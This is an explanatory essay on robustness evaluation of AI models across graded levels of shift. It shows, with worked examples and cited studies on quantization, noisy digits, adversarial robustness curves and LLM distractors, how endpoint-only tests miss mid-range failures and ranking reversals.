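Early deaths are easy to recognise. Toxicologists disagree more about responses that reverse direction in surviving animals, especially for chemicals that interfere with hormones. A small amount of such a chemical may stimulate a tissue, while a large amount makes the tissue less responsive.

Vandenberg (2014), in *Non-Monotonic Dose Responses in Studies of Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals*, argues that these reversals are common. She found them in more than 20% of experiments on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and more than 30% of the studies had at least one outcome that showed a reversal. She concludes that regulators can't safely infer the effects of low doses from the effects of high doses.

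In its draft *State of the Science Evaluation* (2013), the US Environmental Protection Agency accepted that such responses occur, but found them less often in whole animals than in cell experiments, and rarely in outcomes such as disease or reduced fertility. It therefore considered its existing tests unlikely to miss an important hazard. The US National Research Council reviewed the draft in 2014 and criticised it for lacking a consistent method of selecting and weighing studies.

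The two positions are partly compatible, because Vandenberg counted reversals in any measured outcome for one heavily studied chemical, while the agency was mainly concerned with harm to health. Her count also has the same problem as VLM-RobustBench, because some reversals will appear by chance when an experiment has few animals per dose and many outcomes.

### Where the comparison with neural networks fails

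A mouse that dies of lymphoma can't develop a heart tumour later, and a burnt-out LED can't be retested at a lower temperature. But testing doesn't wear out a trained network whose weights stay fixed, so a tester can run it on the same photograph at every severity and see which failure occurs at each. AI testers therefore have much less excuse for relying on the severe result alone.

Accelerated tests also use higher intensity to save time. For some materials, a physical law gives the number of hours at 20 °C that cause as much wear as one hour at 100 °C. No similar law converts an error rate at one severity into an error rate at another, and heavy noise in a photograph does not speed up an effect that light noise would have over time.

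The toxicology figures don't indicate how often masking occurs in neural networks either. Hormone-like chemicals can produce reversals through receptors that respond differently to small and large amounts, and image classifiers have no counterpart to these receptors.

The comparison works better for systems where an early failure prevents a later one. In light snow, a delivery robot may reach a customer's icy front step and fall, while in deep snow it gets stuck at the gate. Testing it in deep snow would reveal nothing about how it behaves on ice.

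## Interactions that show only in the middle of the range

Severe stress can also hide the effect of a second factor. Suppose a company wants to run its image classifier on phones, so it compresses the classifier by storing its numbers with fewer digits. It then measures the percentage of pictures that each version gets right:

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 80 |
| Compressed | 93 | 60 |

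Compression lowers the score by 2 points on clean pictures and 20 on noisy ones. The interaction is the difference between these drops, 20 − 2 = 18 points. Comparing the drops caused by noise gives the same number, since noise lowers the original's score by 15 points and the compressed version's by 33. If the interaction were zero, the combined drop would equal the drop from compression on clean pictures plus the drop from noise for the original.

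Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define an interaction as a combined effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. They warn that the word doesn't imply a physical mechanism by which one factor strengthens or weakens the other.

### Floors and ceilings

A score's *ceiling* is its highest possible value, and its *floor* is its lowest. When two versions of a model both score near the ceiling or both near the floor, their scores can't differ much. If the original gets 3% of very noisy pictures right, compression can't lower that score by more than 3 points, however much it damages the network.

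In a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score that guessing would produce. With four options, that is 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

0.25 + 0.75k.

Suppose the original model can answer 20% of the questions without guessing and the compressed version can answer 4%. With guessing, they will score about 40% and 28%, so the 16-point difference shrinks to 12 points. If neither can answer any questions without guessing, both will score about 25%. A tester who expects a model that has failed completely to score zero might then conclude that both versions still work a little and that compression does no harm.

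### A compressed model that fails one level earlier

Let stress s run from 0 to 5, with these accuracies for the two versions:

original: 1 / (1 + exp(−2(3 − s)))
compressed: 1 / (1 + exp(−2(2 − s)))

In percentages of correct answers:

| Stress level | Original | Compressed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 2.5 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 46.2 |
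| 3 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Compression lowers the score by 46 points at s = 2.5, but a team that tested only at s = 0 and s = 5 would find a gap of 1.6 points both times. The team would probably call compression harmless, and it would find no interaction because the two gaps are equal.

At each stress level, the compressed model is as accurate as the original is one level higher. Compression therefore lowers accuracy substantially only where the original's accuracy falls steeply from one level to the next.

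Testing more levels reveals the problem only if the analysis can detect a gap that rises and then falls. Analysts often fit a regression with a term that multiplies the two factors, which measures whether the gap grows or shrinks steadily. Fitted to the accuracies at levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, that term's coefficient would be zero, because the gap rises and falls symmetrically. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) used such a term to test whether language models get worse at answering questions with no settled answer as they reason for longer. The term suits that prediction of steady decline, but it is not suited to finding a peak in the middle of the range.

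### The same gap in log-odds

The *odds* of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for accuracy p. In the worked example, the log-odds are 2(3 − s) for the original and 2(2 − s) for the compressed version. The gap is 2 at every stress level, so compression divides the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4 throughout.

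There is no interaction on this scale. A critic could say that compression affects the model equally at every level, and that the 46-point peak comes from measuring accuracy in percentages, which shrink differences near 0 and 100. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) gives separate definitions of "no interaction" for plain differences, log-risks and log-odds.

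The critic is right about the mechanism, but users are affected by the number of errors, not by log-odds. At s = 2.5, the compressed classifier gives 46 more wrong answers per 100 pictures than the original, compared with only one or two more at either end of the range. Berrington de González and Cox make a similar point about public health, where plain probabilities may be preferable because their differences correspond to numbers of people. They also hold that a scale people can interpret matters more than one on which effects add up.

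A study of lung cancer shows how an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times, and smokers exposed to asbestos had 43.1 times. Adding the two excess risks to the baseline predicts 30.9, and multiplying the two relative risks predicts 221.3. The observed figure was significantly below 221.3 but not significantly different from 30.9, so there was an interaction on the multiplicative scale but no clear sign of one on the additive scale. The study was meant to find out whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to help them stop smoking. The additive comparison is the relevant one for that purpose, and it suggested that smoking adds about as much risk for these workers as for anyone else, and therefore that they didn't need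 a special programme.

Specialists disagree about which scale, if any, reveals a mechanism. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) reports a consensus among epidemiologists that biological interaction means a departure from additivity. *Missing and spurious interaction in additive, multiplicative and odds ratio models* (2017) argues that all three usual models are biased, and that the additive model can miss real interactions and create false ones.

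Percentage points can show how much harm compression does to a model, for example that it adds 46 errors per 100 pictures at a given noise level. They aren't enough to show that compression makes the model especially fragile to moderate noise, which requires either a gap that also changes with the noise level when measured in log-odds or direct evidence about what happens inside the network.

If the gap in log-odds were constant, a tester could predict the middle of the range from the ends. At s = 2.5, the original's odds of a correct answer are 2.72. Dividing by 7.4 gives odds of 0.37 for the compressed version, which corresponds to an accuracy of 26.9%. But the divisor is hard to measure at the ends, because one of the two outcomes is so rare there. With 1,000 separate clean pictures for each version, the tester would expect two or three errors from the original and 18 from the compressed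 version. The 95% interval for the log-odds gap would then run from about 0.7 to 3.3, and the predicted accuracy at s = 2.5 could be anywhere from 9% to 58%. The tester would also have to assume that the gap stays constant between the ends, which is itself in question.

Guessing distorts the log-odds scale too. If the percentages in the worked example were the shares of questions each version could answer without guessing on a four-option test, the log-odds gap in accuracy would be 2.0 at s = 0, 1.6 at s = 2.5 and 0.06 at s = 5. Guessing alone would produce this apparent interaction. To correct for it, an analyst can first estimate the share answered without guessing as (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, then compare that share on either scale.

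### Interactions that survive a change of scale

Some interactions appear in both percentage points and log-odds. The table shows two hypothetical ways of compressing the same model. A positive gap means the original model is better.

| | Clean | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: % correct | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Method A: % correct | 88 | 40 | 38 |
| Method A: gap in points | 2 | 30 | 2 |
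| Method A: gap in log-odds | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Method B: % correct | 91 | 55 | 43 |
| Method B: gap in points | −1 | 15 | −3 |
| Method B: gap in log-odds | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

With method A, the gap at moderate stress is 15 times the clean gap in percentage points and about six times in log-odds. None of the scores is close to 0 or 100, so a floor or ceiling can't explain the small gaps at the ends of the stress range. Some scale would still remove the interaction, but only by treating the step from 38% to 40% as equal to the step from 40% to 70%, which would make the result impossible to interpret.

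Method B improves the model slightly at both ends of the range and harms it in the middle. Rescaling accuracy cannot remove this interaction, because any scale that preserves the order of accuracies leaves the same version ahead at each level. Berrington de González and Cox consider such reversals rare but usually of great interest. In one of their examples, a type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women.

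The compression example in the first section's table also holds on any scale, because its two error rates are equal at both ends but not in the middle, and equal numbers stay equal when the scale changes. But real test results can't establish exact equality. A gap of one or two points near a ceiling may look like zero and still be large in log-odds, as in the worked example.

### Compressed detectors in noisy photographs

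Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, crossed compression with noise in five sizes of YOLO12, a network that finds objects in photographs. They compressed it by *quantization*, which stores and processes a network's numbers with fewer bits, here 8 instead of 32. Their score, mAP, runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. "Medium" was the strongest noise they used. Their published scores and percentage losses give these costs of quantization, in mAP points:

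| Model size | Clean | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Small | 6.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Large | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Extra-large | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The large model looks like the worked example. Testing only the two ends would show a loss of 2 to 3 points from quantization and miss the 5.6-point loss in between. Converting the scores to log-odds gives gaps of 0.11, 0.23 and 0.09, so the gap is still largest in the middle. This is only a rough check, because mAP isn't a share of correct answers.

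The peak is nevertheless weak evidence. Quantization needs sample pictures to set the range of the numbers, and Karimov and colleagues made one version with clean samples and another with a mix of clean and degraded samples. In the second version of the large model, the drops were 2.7, 2.8 and 2.0 points, with almost no peak. The two versions scored the same on clean photographs, and their percentage losses under medium noise, medium blur and a mix of degradations agreed to within 0.1. A difference only at low noise could be a measurement or copying error, and the study gives no error bars to help decide.

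The nano model is a real example in which the choice of scale changes which version looks more sensitive to noise. Between clean photographs and medium noise, the full-precision version lost 24.0 points and the quantized version lost 20.1. As a share of their clean scores, though, the quantized version lost slightly more, 60.6% against 59.3%. Karimov and colleagues use this second measure and conclude that 8-bit models are consistently more sensitive to noise. In log-odds, the gap between the two nano versions is 0.31, 0.36 and 0.27 as noise rises from none to medium, so most of the narrowing in points under medium noise comes from both scores approaching the floor.

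For the extra-large model, quantization did the most harm at the strongest noise, so an endpoint test would have detected it. Such a test would also have detected the harm reported in *Recti-Q* (2026). Reducing the weights of DeiT image classifiers to 4 bits lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on standard tests, but it lowered one classifier's accuracy by 5.62 points under the most severe change in contrast.

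### Other studies of compression and corruption

In *CrowdCC*, a much larger study, Hasan and Peng (2026) found no consistent interaction between quantization and corruption. They tested 26 models that estimate how many people are in a picture, using four datasets and 23 corruptions at three severities. For each model and dataset, they calculated how much corruption raised the error, as a percentage of the error on clean images. Quantization to 8 bits lowered this percentage in 60 of the 104 comparisons and raised it in 44, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.141).

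Quantization changed individual models' results by a median of 1.91 percentage points in either direction, compared with 0.04 for 16-bit versions. But these figures average the three severities, so they would hide a change that occurred mainly at the middle one.

Hasan and Peng also found an interaction that reverses depending on whether error is measured in people or as a share of the crowd. Corruption raised the average error by 4.9 people in the sparsest quarter of the pictures and by 32.1 people in the densest. As a share of the crowd, the increase was 8.7% in the sparsest quarter and 4.3% in the densest. An organiser who must keep a square below a fixed number of people needs the error in people, while the percentage is more useful for judging how well a model copes with corruption in crowds of different sizes.

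*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) covers more than 700,000 evaluation runs of quantized vision-language models, but applies its artificial corruptions only at severity 3. Testing at this one level can detect harm in the middle of the range but, like averaging across severities, can't show whether the same harm occurs at the ends.

Studies of *pruning*, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, have given mixed results. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruned networks lost more accuracy on ImageNet-C than unpruned ones, especially after heavy pruning. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021), removing 30% of a detector's filters left its accuracy on clean street scenes unchanged but made it more sensitive to distortions. An endpoint test with a severe setting might well have detected either effect.

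*Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) is more informative about the middle of the range because it reports all five severities of CIFAR-10-C separately for each amount of pruning. Pruning individual weights left two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-110, as robust as before at every severity. Pruning whole channels of another network, ResNet-164, made it less robust at every severity, not just the middle ones.

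### Text descriptions in degraded video

Some video trackers accept a written description of the object to follow, such as "girl in red sitting on the right side of the table". One might expect the description to matter most in moderately degraded video, because the tracker can manage without it when the picture is clear and can't match it to anything when the picture is ruined.

Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *DISTRACT*, ran an experiment that could test this. They gave five trackers a clean first frame with the target marked, then degraded the rest of the video with blur, noise, pixelation or compression, each at six levels from S0 (clean) to S5. They also gave the trackers a text that described the target, a competing object in the same video or an unrelated object, or that was neutral. They measured the effect of text as the share of frames in which the tracker stayed on the target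 with the correct description, minus the share with one of the other texts.

Three of the trackers hardly responded to the meaning of the text. Swapping one text for another changed their accuracy by at most about 2 points, averaged over the range. With the correct description, they stayed on the target in 62 to 68% of clean frames, so a floor or ceiling effect does not explain this null result.

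The other two, Molmo2 and JointNLT, showed 14 clear text effects on clean video. Between S0 and S5, four of these shrank significantly under at least one kind of degradation, and one of the four shrank significantly under every kind. The other ten showed no significant change at S5, but Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar caution that this doesn't mean they stayed the same.

The researchers were right to be cautious. On clean dance videos, Molmo2 stayed on the target 25.3 points more often with the correct description than with the competitor's. At S5, this advantage was 16 to 26 points smaller, depending on the degradation, and had nearly vanished under three of the four degradations. None of these drops was significant, probably because the dance clips came from only 13 source videos. The 25.3-point advantage was also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had chosen some of the clips for the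 fact that the wrong description misled Molmo2. Across all eligible clips, the advantage on clean video was 18.0 points.

A floor also limits the effects at S5. With the correct description, JointNLT stayed on the target in 43.6% of clean frames but only 19.3% of frames at S5, averaged over datasets and degradations. At that accuracy, the correct description can't beat another text by more than 19.3 points on average. The strongest noise left almost nothing to track. The noisy frames scored 0.02 on a standard similarity measure that gives identical pictures a score of 1.

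Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar ran the trackers at every level from S0 to S5 but tested only the change between those two ends. They summarize the whole range with the area under the absolute gap between two texts. Dividing that area by the five steps gives an average gap between the correct and the competing description of about 9 points for Molmo2 and 7 for JointNLT. The gap on clean video was about 13 points for both trackers, so the averages show no sign that text mattered more in the middle.

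A peak in one of the 16 combinations of four datasets and four kinds of degradation could still be lost in the average. It wouldn't appear in the list of 14 effects either, because that list included only effects that were clear on clean video, which excludes a description that helped only at S2 and S3.

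## Model rankings that change with the degree of shift

A team choosing between several models needs their ranking more than their exact error rates. Suppose a farm compares two camera systems that find weeds. In clear air, system A finds 95% of the weeds and system B finds 93%. In thick dust, A finds 40% and B finds 55%. The two response curves must cross somewhere in between. If the farm tests only these two conditions, it learns that the better choice depends on the dust, but not how much dust it takes for B to become the better choice.

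A system can outperform another at both the lowest and highest levels of shift but do worse in between, as in the earlier example of a ranking reversal. This requires their performance curves to cross at least twice.

### Noisy digits and more than 20 training methods

Li and colleagues studied how well a model's accuracy at one degree of shift predicts its accuracy at others. They added random noise to the MNIST handwritten digits at ten levels, with a standard deviation that rose in equal steps from 0.08 to 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For two other graded data sets, they rotated the digits by up to 80 degrees, and darkened CIFAR-10 photographs while adding the grain that cameras produce in low light.

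For the main comparison, they trained classifiers on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise. They used standard training and more than 20 *domain generalization* methods, which are designed to learn patterns that hold across all the conditions in the training data. For each method, they trained 20 models with different starting weights and settings.

For each method, the table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the three models that did best at level 4. The small network has about 0.37 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million. CAD and Mixup are two of the alternative methods.

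| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network: standard training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network: CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network: Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50: standard training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50: CAD | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-50: Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

With one more step of noise, the small network lost 30 points under standard training. The ranking also changed. CAD led Mixup by 0.9 points at level 4 but trailed it by 10.6 at level 6. The lead at level 4 is about as large as the spread among the three CAD models, so the change is closer to a tie becoming a clear loss than to a full reversal.

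Most of the ranking stayed the same, however. Li and colleagues report these results for nine methods, or 36 pairs. Between levels 4 and 6, only four pairs changed order in the small network and six in ResNet-50. Replacing the small network with ResNet-50 at level 4 reversed 25 pairs. For a team using this table to choose a training method, testing the wrong network would therefore be a greater risk than testing the wrong noise level.

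Li and colleagues also picked the five best models at each level, regardless of method, and followed them across the whole range. Models that did best under mild noise were often much worse than others under strong noise. Unless the same models win at both level 4 and level 10, the two groups' curves have to meet, because each group was chosen for being the best at its own level. Only the size of the differences is therefore informative. It shrank with larger networks and with training data from more noise levels, but the differences didn't disappear.

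### Nearly equal at both ends and 30 points apart between them

The detailed results contain a better example of what an endpoint test can miss. For these results, Li and colleagues chose each method's models by accuracy on clean digits, as a team without noisy test data would have to. The table compares standard training with CausIRL-CORAL, which encourages a network to represent clean and noisy training pictures similarly.

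| Noise level | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.4 | 82.7 | 48.4 | 22.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| CausIRL-CORAL | 99.5 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 49.9 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 12.1 | 30.3 | 27.9 | 16.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Both methods are near maximum accuracy on clean digits, and at level 10 both are close to 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits. A tester with only these two results would see no reason to prefer either method and miss a 30-point difference at level 4. This pair stands out among more than 20 methods, so the typical difference is smaller. But the 30-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because models trained by the same method differed from their average at level 4 by only about 7 to 10 points.

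CausIRL-CORAL leads at every level here, so the top rank doesn't change. Standard training and another method, RSC, come closer to a reversal, but it appears only at intermediate levels. Standard training leads by 0.14 points both on clean digits and at level 10, while RSC leads by 7.6 points at level 4. None of these leads is large enough to rule out chance, and at level 10 both methods do no better than guessing.

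Choosing models by clean accuracy also led to lower accuracy at level 4 within a single method. The standard models with the best clean accuracy scored 48.4% at level 4, against 77.8% for the small-network models chosen by their accuracy at that level. Clean accuracy was so close to its ceiling that it barely differed between models.

Accuracy falls at every step shown in both tables, so these results are not evidence that failures peak at an intermediate level of shift. They do support the claim that different models reach their thresholds at different levels and that their accuracy curves cross. The pictures are small and the task is easy, so the size of the differences may not carry over to larger problems.

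### Local strokes and overall shapes

Li and colleagues suggest that networks fail at different noise levels because they rely on different features. In their account, standard training favours the features that best predict the digit in the training data, which here are small local details such as part of a stroke. Those details remain useful under mild noise. Once the noise destroys them, the network has few other features to use, and its accuracy collapses.

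GradCAM highlights the regions of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. Applied to the best standard model and the best CAD model, it showed that the standard model relied more on local details and the CAD model more on the overall shape of the digit.

This fits the small network's results but is a weak test of the explanation, because GradCAM shows where a network gets its evidence but doesn't show what would happen if that evidence were removed. An experiment could blur or cut up individual strokes while preserving the overall shape, then check whether the standard model fails first. The explanation also can't by itself account for ResNet-50, where standard training beat CAD by 18 to 33 points at levels 4 to 6. Either CAD doesn't make every network rely on overall shape, or that reliance isn't enough to withstand noise.

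### Training on severe data as protection against mild shift

A developer who can't collect data at every level of shift might train on clean and severely shifted data and hope that the network learns to handle the levels in between. Li and colleagues tested this approach with standard training, averaging results over 20 models for each combination of levels.

Networks trained on strong noise were generally more robust to milder noise too. Training on strongly rotated digits didn't guarantee good accuracy at smaller angles, and at the smallest angles it could give lower accuracy than training on upright digits alone. For dark photographs, adding training pictures from level 5 made the networks robust to milder darkness, but adding darker pictures from level 10 made them significantly worse at mild levels and even on clean photographs.

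One possible reason is that a network that can recognise a digit through heavy noise can use the same features when there is less noise. A digit rotated by 80 degrees has its strokes in different places from one rotated by 20 degrees, so learning to recognise the first may not help with the second. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation. They conclude that for some tasks a developer may need training data from each level of shift at which the model has to work.

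The total number of training digits stayed the same, so adding rotated digits halved the number of upright ones. This may account for part of the harm at small angles, but probably not all of it, since the noise experiment involved the same halving and still improved robustness at mild levels.

Of all their experiments, this one is the most likely to produce an error rate that peaks at intermediate severity. The network is trained only on clean and severely shifted images, which are the same two conditions that an endpoint test measures. Good results at both ends would therefore be particularly poor evidence about performance in between. However, the harm they describe is relative to networks trained only on clean data, so it doesn't establish that the error rate was higher in the middle than at both ends.

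### CLIP against networks trained from scratch

Many developers start from a large network that someone else has trained. Li and colleagues tested whether this makes a classifier more robust across the range of shift, using CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. They kept CLIP's network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, a procedure called *linear probing*. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch on the digits.

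On clean digits, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and the network trained from scratch did equally well. With only level 1 noise, CLIP fell more than 40 points behind, and the gap kept growing until the noise reached a moderate level. Li and colleagues think CLIP fell behind because such noise is very rare in its training images.

Rotation is more common in ordinary pictures, and the ranking did change with the degree of rotation. The pre-trained networks were slightly worse under mild to moderate rotation and much better under strong rotation. A test with only strong rotation would favour pre-training, but a developer whose users tilt their pages slightly would do a little better without it.

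These results don't separate the effect of pre-training from that of leaving the network unchanged, because training from scratch fitted every layer to the digits, which wasn't done for CLIP. Including some noisy digits in linear probing sometimes made the pre-trained networks much more robust, which suggests that much of their weakness comes from how developers adapt them.

Li and colleagues also compared CLIP with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, using photographs of 15 kinds of bird. The ImageNet networks were generally more robust to both noise and low resolution, and their advantage started small and grew as the images degraded. But the photographs came from ImageNet, so those networks had already been trained to classify these birds, and their advantage is not good evidence that ImageNet is the better starting point for other tasks.

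### Adversarial robustness curves that cross

Researchers who study adversarial attacks had described crossing curves several years earlier. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing a score at one attack budget ε with a curve of a model's error rate at every budget. The true curve never falls as the budget grows, but two models' curves can still cross.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found several changes in rank among small networks trained on CIFAR-10 as attacks grew stronger. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each network got wrong under attack, and the last column ranks the networks from best to worst. KW and the two MMR methods are alternatives to ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures.

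| Attack size | Adversarial training | KW | MMR + adversarial training | MMR-UNIV | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 54 | Adversarial, MMR +, KW, UNIV |
| 4/255 | 68 | 57 | 63 | 74 | KW, MMR +, adversarial, UNIV |
| 8/255 | 92 | 73 | 84 | 91 | KW, MMR +, UNIV, adversarial |

Adversarial training goes from best to worst as the attack grows, but no pair changes order more than once across the three attack sizes, so testing only 1/255 and 8/255 would reveal every reversal in the table. A reader who has results at only one size is more likely to miss a reversal. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences and found that 12 reported a single size.

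They also proved that there is no general limit to how often two curves can cross. For any two lists of attack sizes with no sizes in common, one can construct a data set and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every size on the first list and the other is better at every size on the second. Neither classifier makes errors without an attack.

The idea behind the proof is simple enough to show with suitcases. Light suitcases weigh 5 or 9 kg and heavy ones 33 or 37 kg. Classifier A calls everything above 10 kg heavy, and classifier B calls everything above 30 kg heavy, so both are always right when the scale is honest. An attacker can then shift the reading by up to ε kg. A's only weak spot is light suitcases close to 10 kg, and B's is heavy suitcases close to 30 kg. If 9 kg suitcases make up 20% of the total, 5 kg ones 30%, 33 kg ones 30% and 37 kg ones 20%, the errors are:

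| Largest shift in the reading | 0 kg | 2 kg | 4 kg | 6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A: % wrong | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Classifier B: % wrong | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Model B is better at 2 kg and 6 kg, but model A is better at 4 kg. Although neither model's error rate falls as weight increases, a comparison at only 2 and 6 kg would wrongly suggest that B is also better at 4 kg. Adding more groups of suitcases at suitable weights would make the ranking reverse any number of times. The proof shows that these reversals are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur in real networks.

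*Adversarial Frontiers* examines how rankings change with attack size for 30 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking, tests each at one standard attack size. With size measured as the overall distance between the original and altered images, changing it moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places. With size measured as the largest change to any pixel, changing it moved all 10 ImageNet models by at least two places.

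Under the largest-change measure, though, the researchers observed only one pair of models whose curves crossed above the standard size. For ten models to move at least two places each, at least ten pairs must trade places, so most of those swaps must have happened at smaller sizes. Some may also be due to chance, because each model was tested on 1,000 pictures, and a handful of pictures can change the order of two models with similar accuracy.

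The paper avoids choosing a shift size by ranking models on the area under the robustness curve, as a share of the area that an ideal combination of all the tested models would reach. Like the mean corruption error, this score can be the same for two models with opposite strengths.

### Moderate noise and the choice of clinical models

Results in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) count against always comparing models at a moderate level of shift, even though the noisy digits might suggest doing so. The paper's method is meant to help hospitals choose between prediction models when they have few patients to test them on. It makes 100 noisy copies of the test set, scores every candidate on each copy, and selects the one with the highest 25th-percentile score, so that a model can't win through a few lucky results.

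The researchers first used artificial patients with five measurements, only two of which carried information about the disease. The ten candidates were logistic regressions, simple statistical models that each used a different pair of measurements. The right candidate was therefore known to be the one that used the two informative measurements. For each combination of settings, the researchers generated 5,000 data sets and compared how often their method and an ordinary test without added noise found the right candidate.

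When sick and healthy patients were moderately easy to tell apart, the method's advantage often shrank at a noise level of 0.01 and recovered at 0.1, the strongest level tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-range noise was strong enough to reorder the candidate models but too weak to consistently separate stable models from unstable ones. Very weak noise worked best when the two groups were hard to tell apart, and strong noise worked best when they were easy to tell apart.

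The explanation for the dip is a conjecture, and the effects are small. With 50 patients who were hard to tell apart, even the best noise level led the method to the right candidate only 42 to 65 more times in 5,000 attempts, or about 1%. The dip also didn't occur on every performance measure.

On data from real patients, moderate noise often worked well. The candidate models were small decision trees, and the researchers judged each choice on patients outside the 100 used for selection. For cervical cancer, when a clinic could follow up only a tenth of its patients, the method did best with noise of 0.01. It chose the better model in 18 of 30 trials, against 8 for the ordinary test, with 4 ties. For breast cancer, it did best with noise of 0.2 to 0.3, choosing the better model in 13 of 25 trials, against 5 for the ordinary test. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance,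 because the researchers picked the best noise level after seeing the results.

Which level counts as intermediate also depends on the range tested. In the artificial data, 0.01 was a mid-range level because the scale rose in factors of ten from one millionth to a tenth. For the real patients, Zhang and colleagues extended the scale to 0.5 and expressed each measurement in units of its own standard deviation, so noise of 0.01 was very mild, changing a measurement by about a hundredth of its normal variation between patients. Level 4 in the digit experiment, however, was strong enough to make some classifiers fail on half the pictures while others still read most correctly.

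## Language models and agents under graded pressure

Stress on a language model is harder to rank than noise in a photograph. Suppose a shop's chat assistant is not allowed to refund opened goods. One customer asks politely for a refund, another asks five times, and a third threatens to sue. Most people would call the threat the strongest pressure, but the assistant might break the rule most often for customers who keep asking. A tester who numbers these requests 1, 2 and 3 and finds the most violations at level 2 may have found a failure that peaks at intermediate stress, or may have put the levels in the wrong order.

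### Which stress levels have a real order

| Stress variable | Example of rising levels | Are the steps truly ordered? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 2, 5 and 10% of letters changed | Yes, if each level keeps the earlier errors and adds more |
| Length of context | 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | Yes, but the added text also changes what the model reads |
| Share of misleading documents | 0, 10 and 100% | Yes, at a fixed length |
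| Relevance of a distracting passage | Another subject, same subject, almost the same question | Only roughly |
| Strength of a misleading hint | "Perhaps B", "surely B", "the answer key has B" | Only by the tester's judgment |
| Pressure to break a rule | A deadline in six months, a week or an hour | Within one kind of pressure, but not between kinds |

When a test adds typing errors in steps, each step should keep the errors from the one before, because ten errors in unimportant words can do less damage than one that turns "now" into "not". *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) meets this condition for distracting text. Its longer prompts keep every distractor from the shorter ones and add new ones.

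Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters worked on three kinds of problem: arithmetic stories, chains of linked statements ("A becomes B, B turns into C") and analogies that follow a hidden rule. In one experiment, the models also had to do a second task, which was remembering three words, counting keywords or doing a sum. These second tasks had no consistent order of difficulty across the three kinds of problem, although they look like rising levels of effort. Counting reduced accuracy most in the arithmetic stories (by 6.1 points), the sum did so in the chains (2.9), and remembering words narrowly did so in the analogies (6.5).

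The stress levels in another experiment had a clearer order. Gupta and colleagues left the statements in sequence, shuffled them within each problem, or shuffled them across all the problems in the prompt. The table gives the five models' average accuracy, in percent, on 200 problems of each kind.

| | In order | Shuffled within problems | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic stories | 89.5 | 76.3 | 55.1 |
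| Chains | 97.9 | 95.4 | 83.7 |
| Analogies | 49.7 | 29.0 | 18.5 |

Accuracy fell at both steps in all three, and most of the drops are many times their standard errors of 0.5 to 2.4 points. An endpoint test would have found the worst case every time, but it would have missed that a mild shuffle causes two thirds of the total accuracy loss in the analogies and less than a fifth in the chains.

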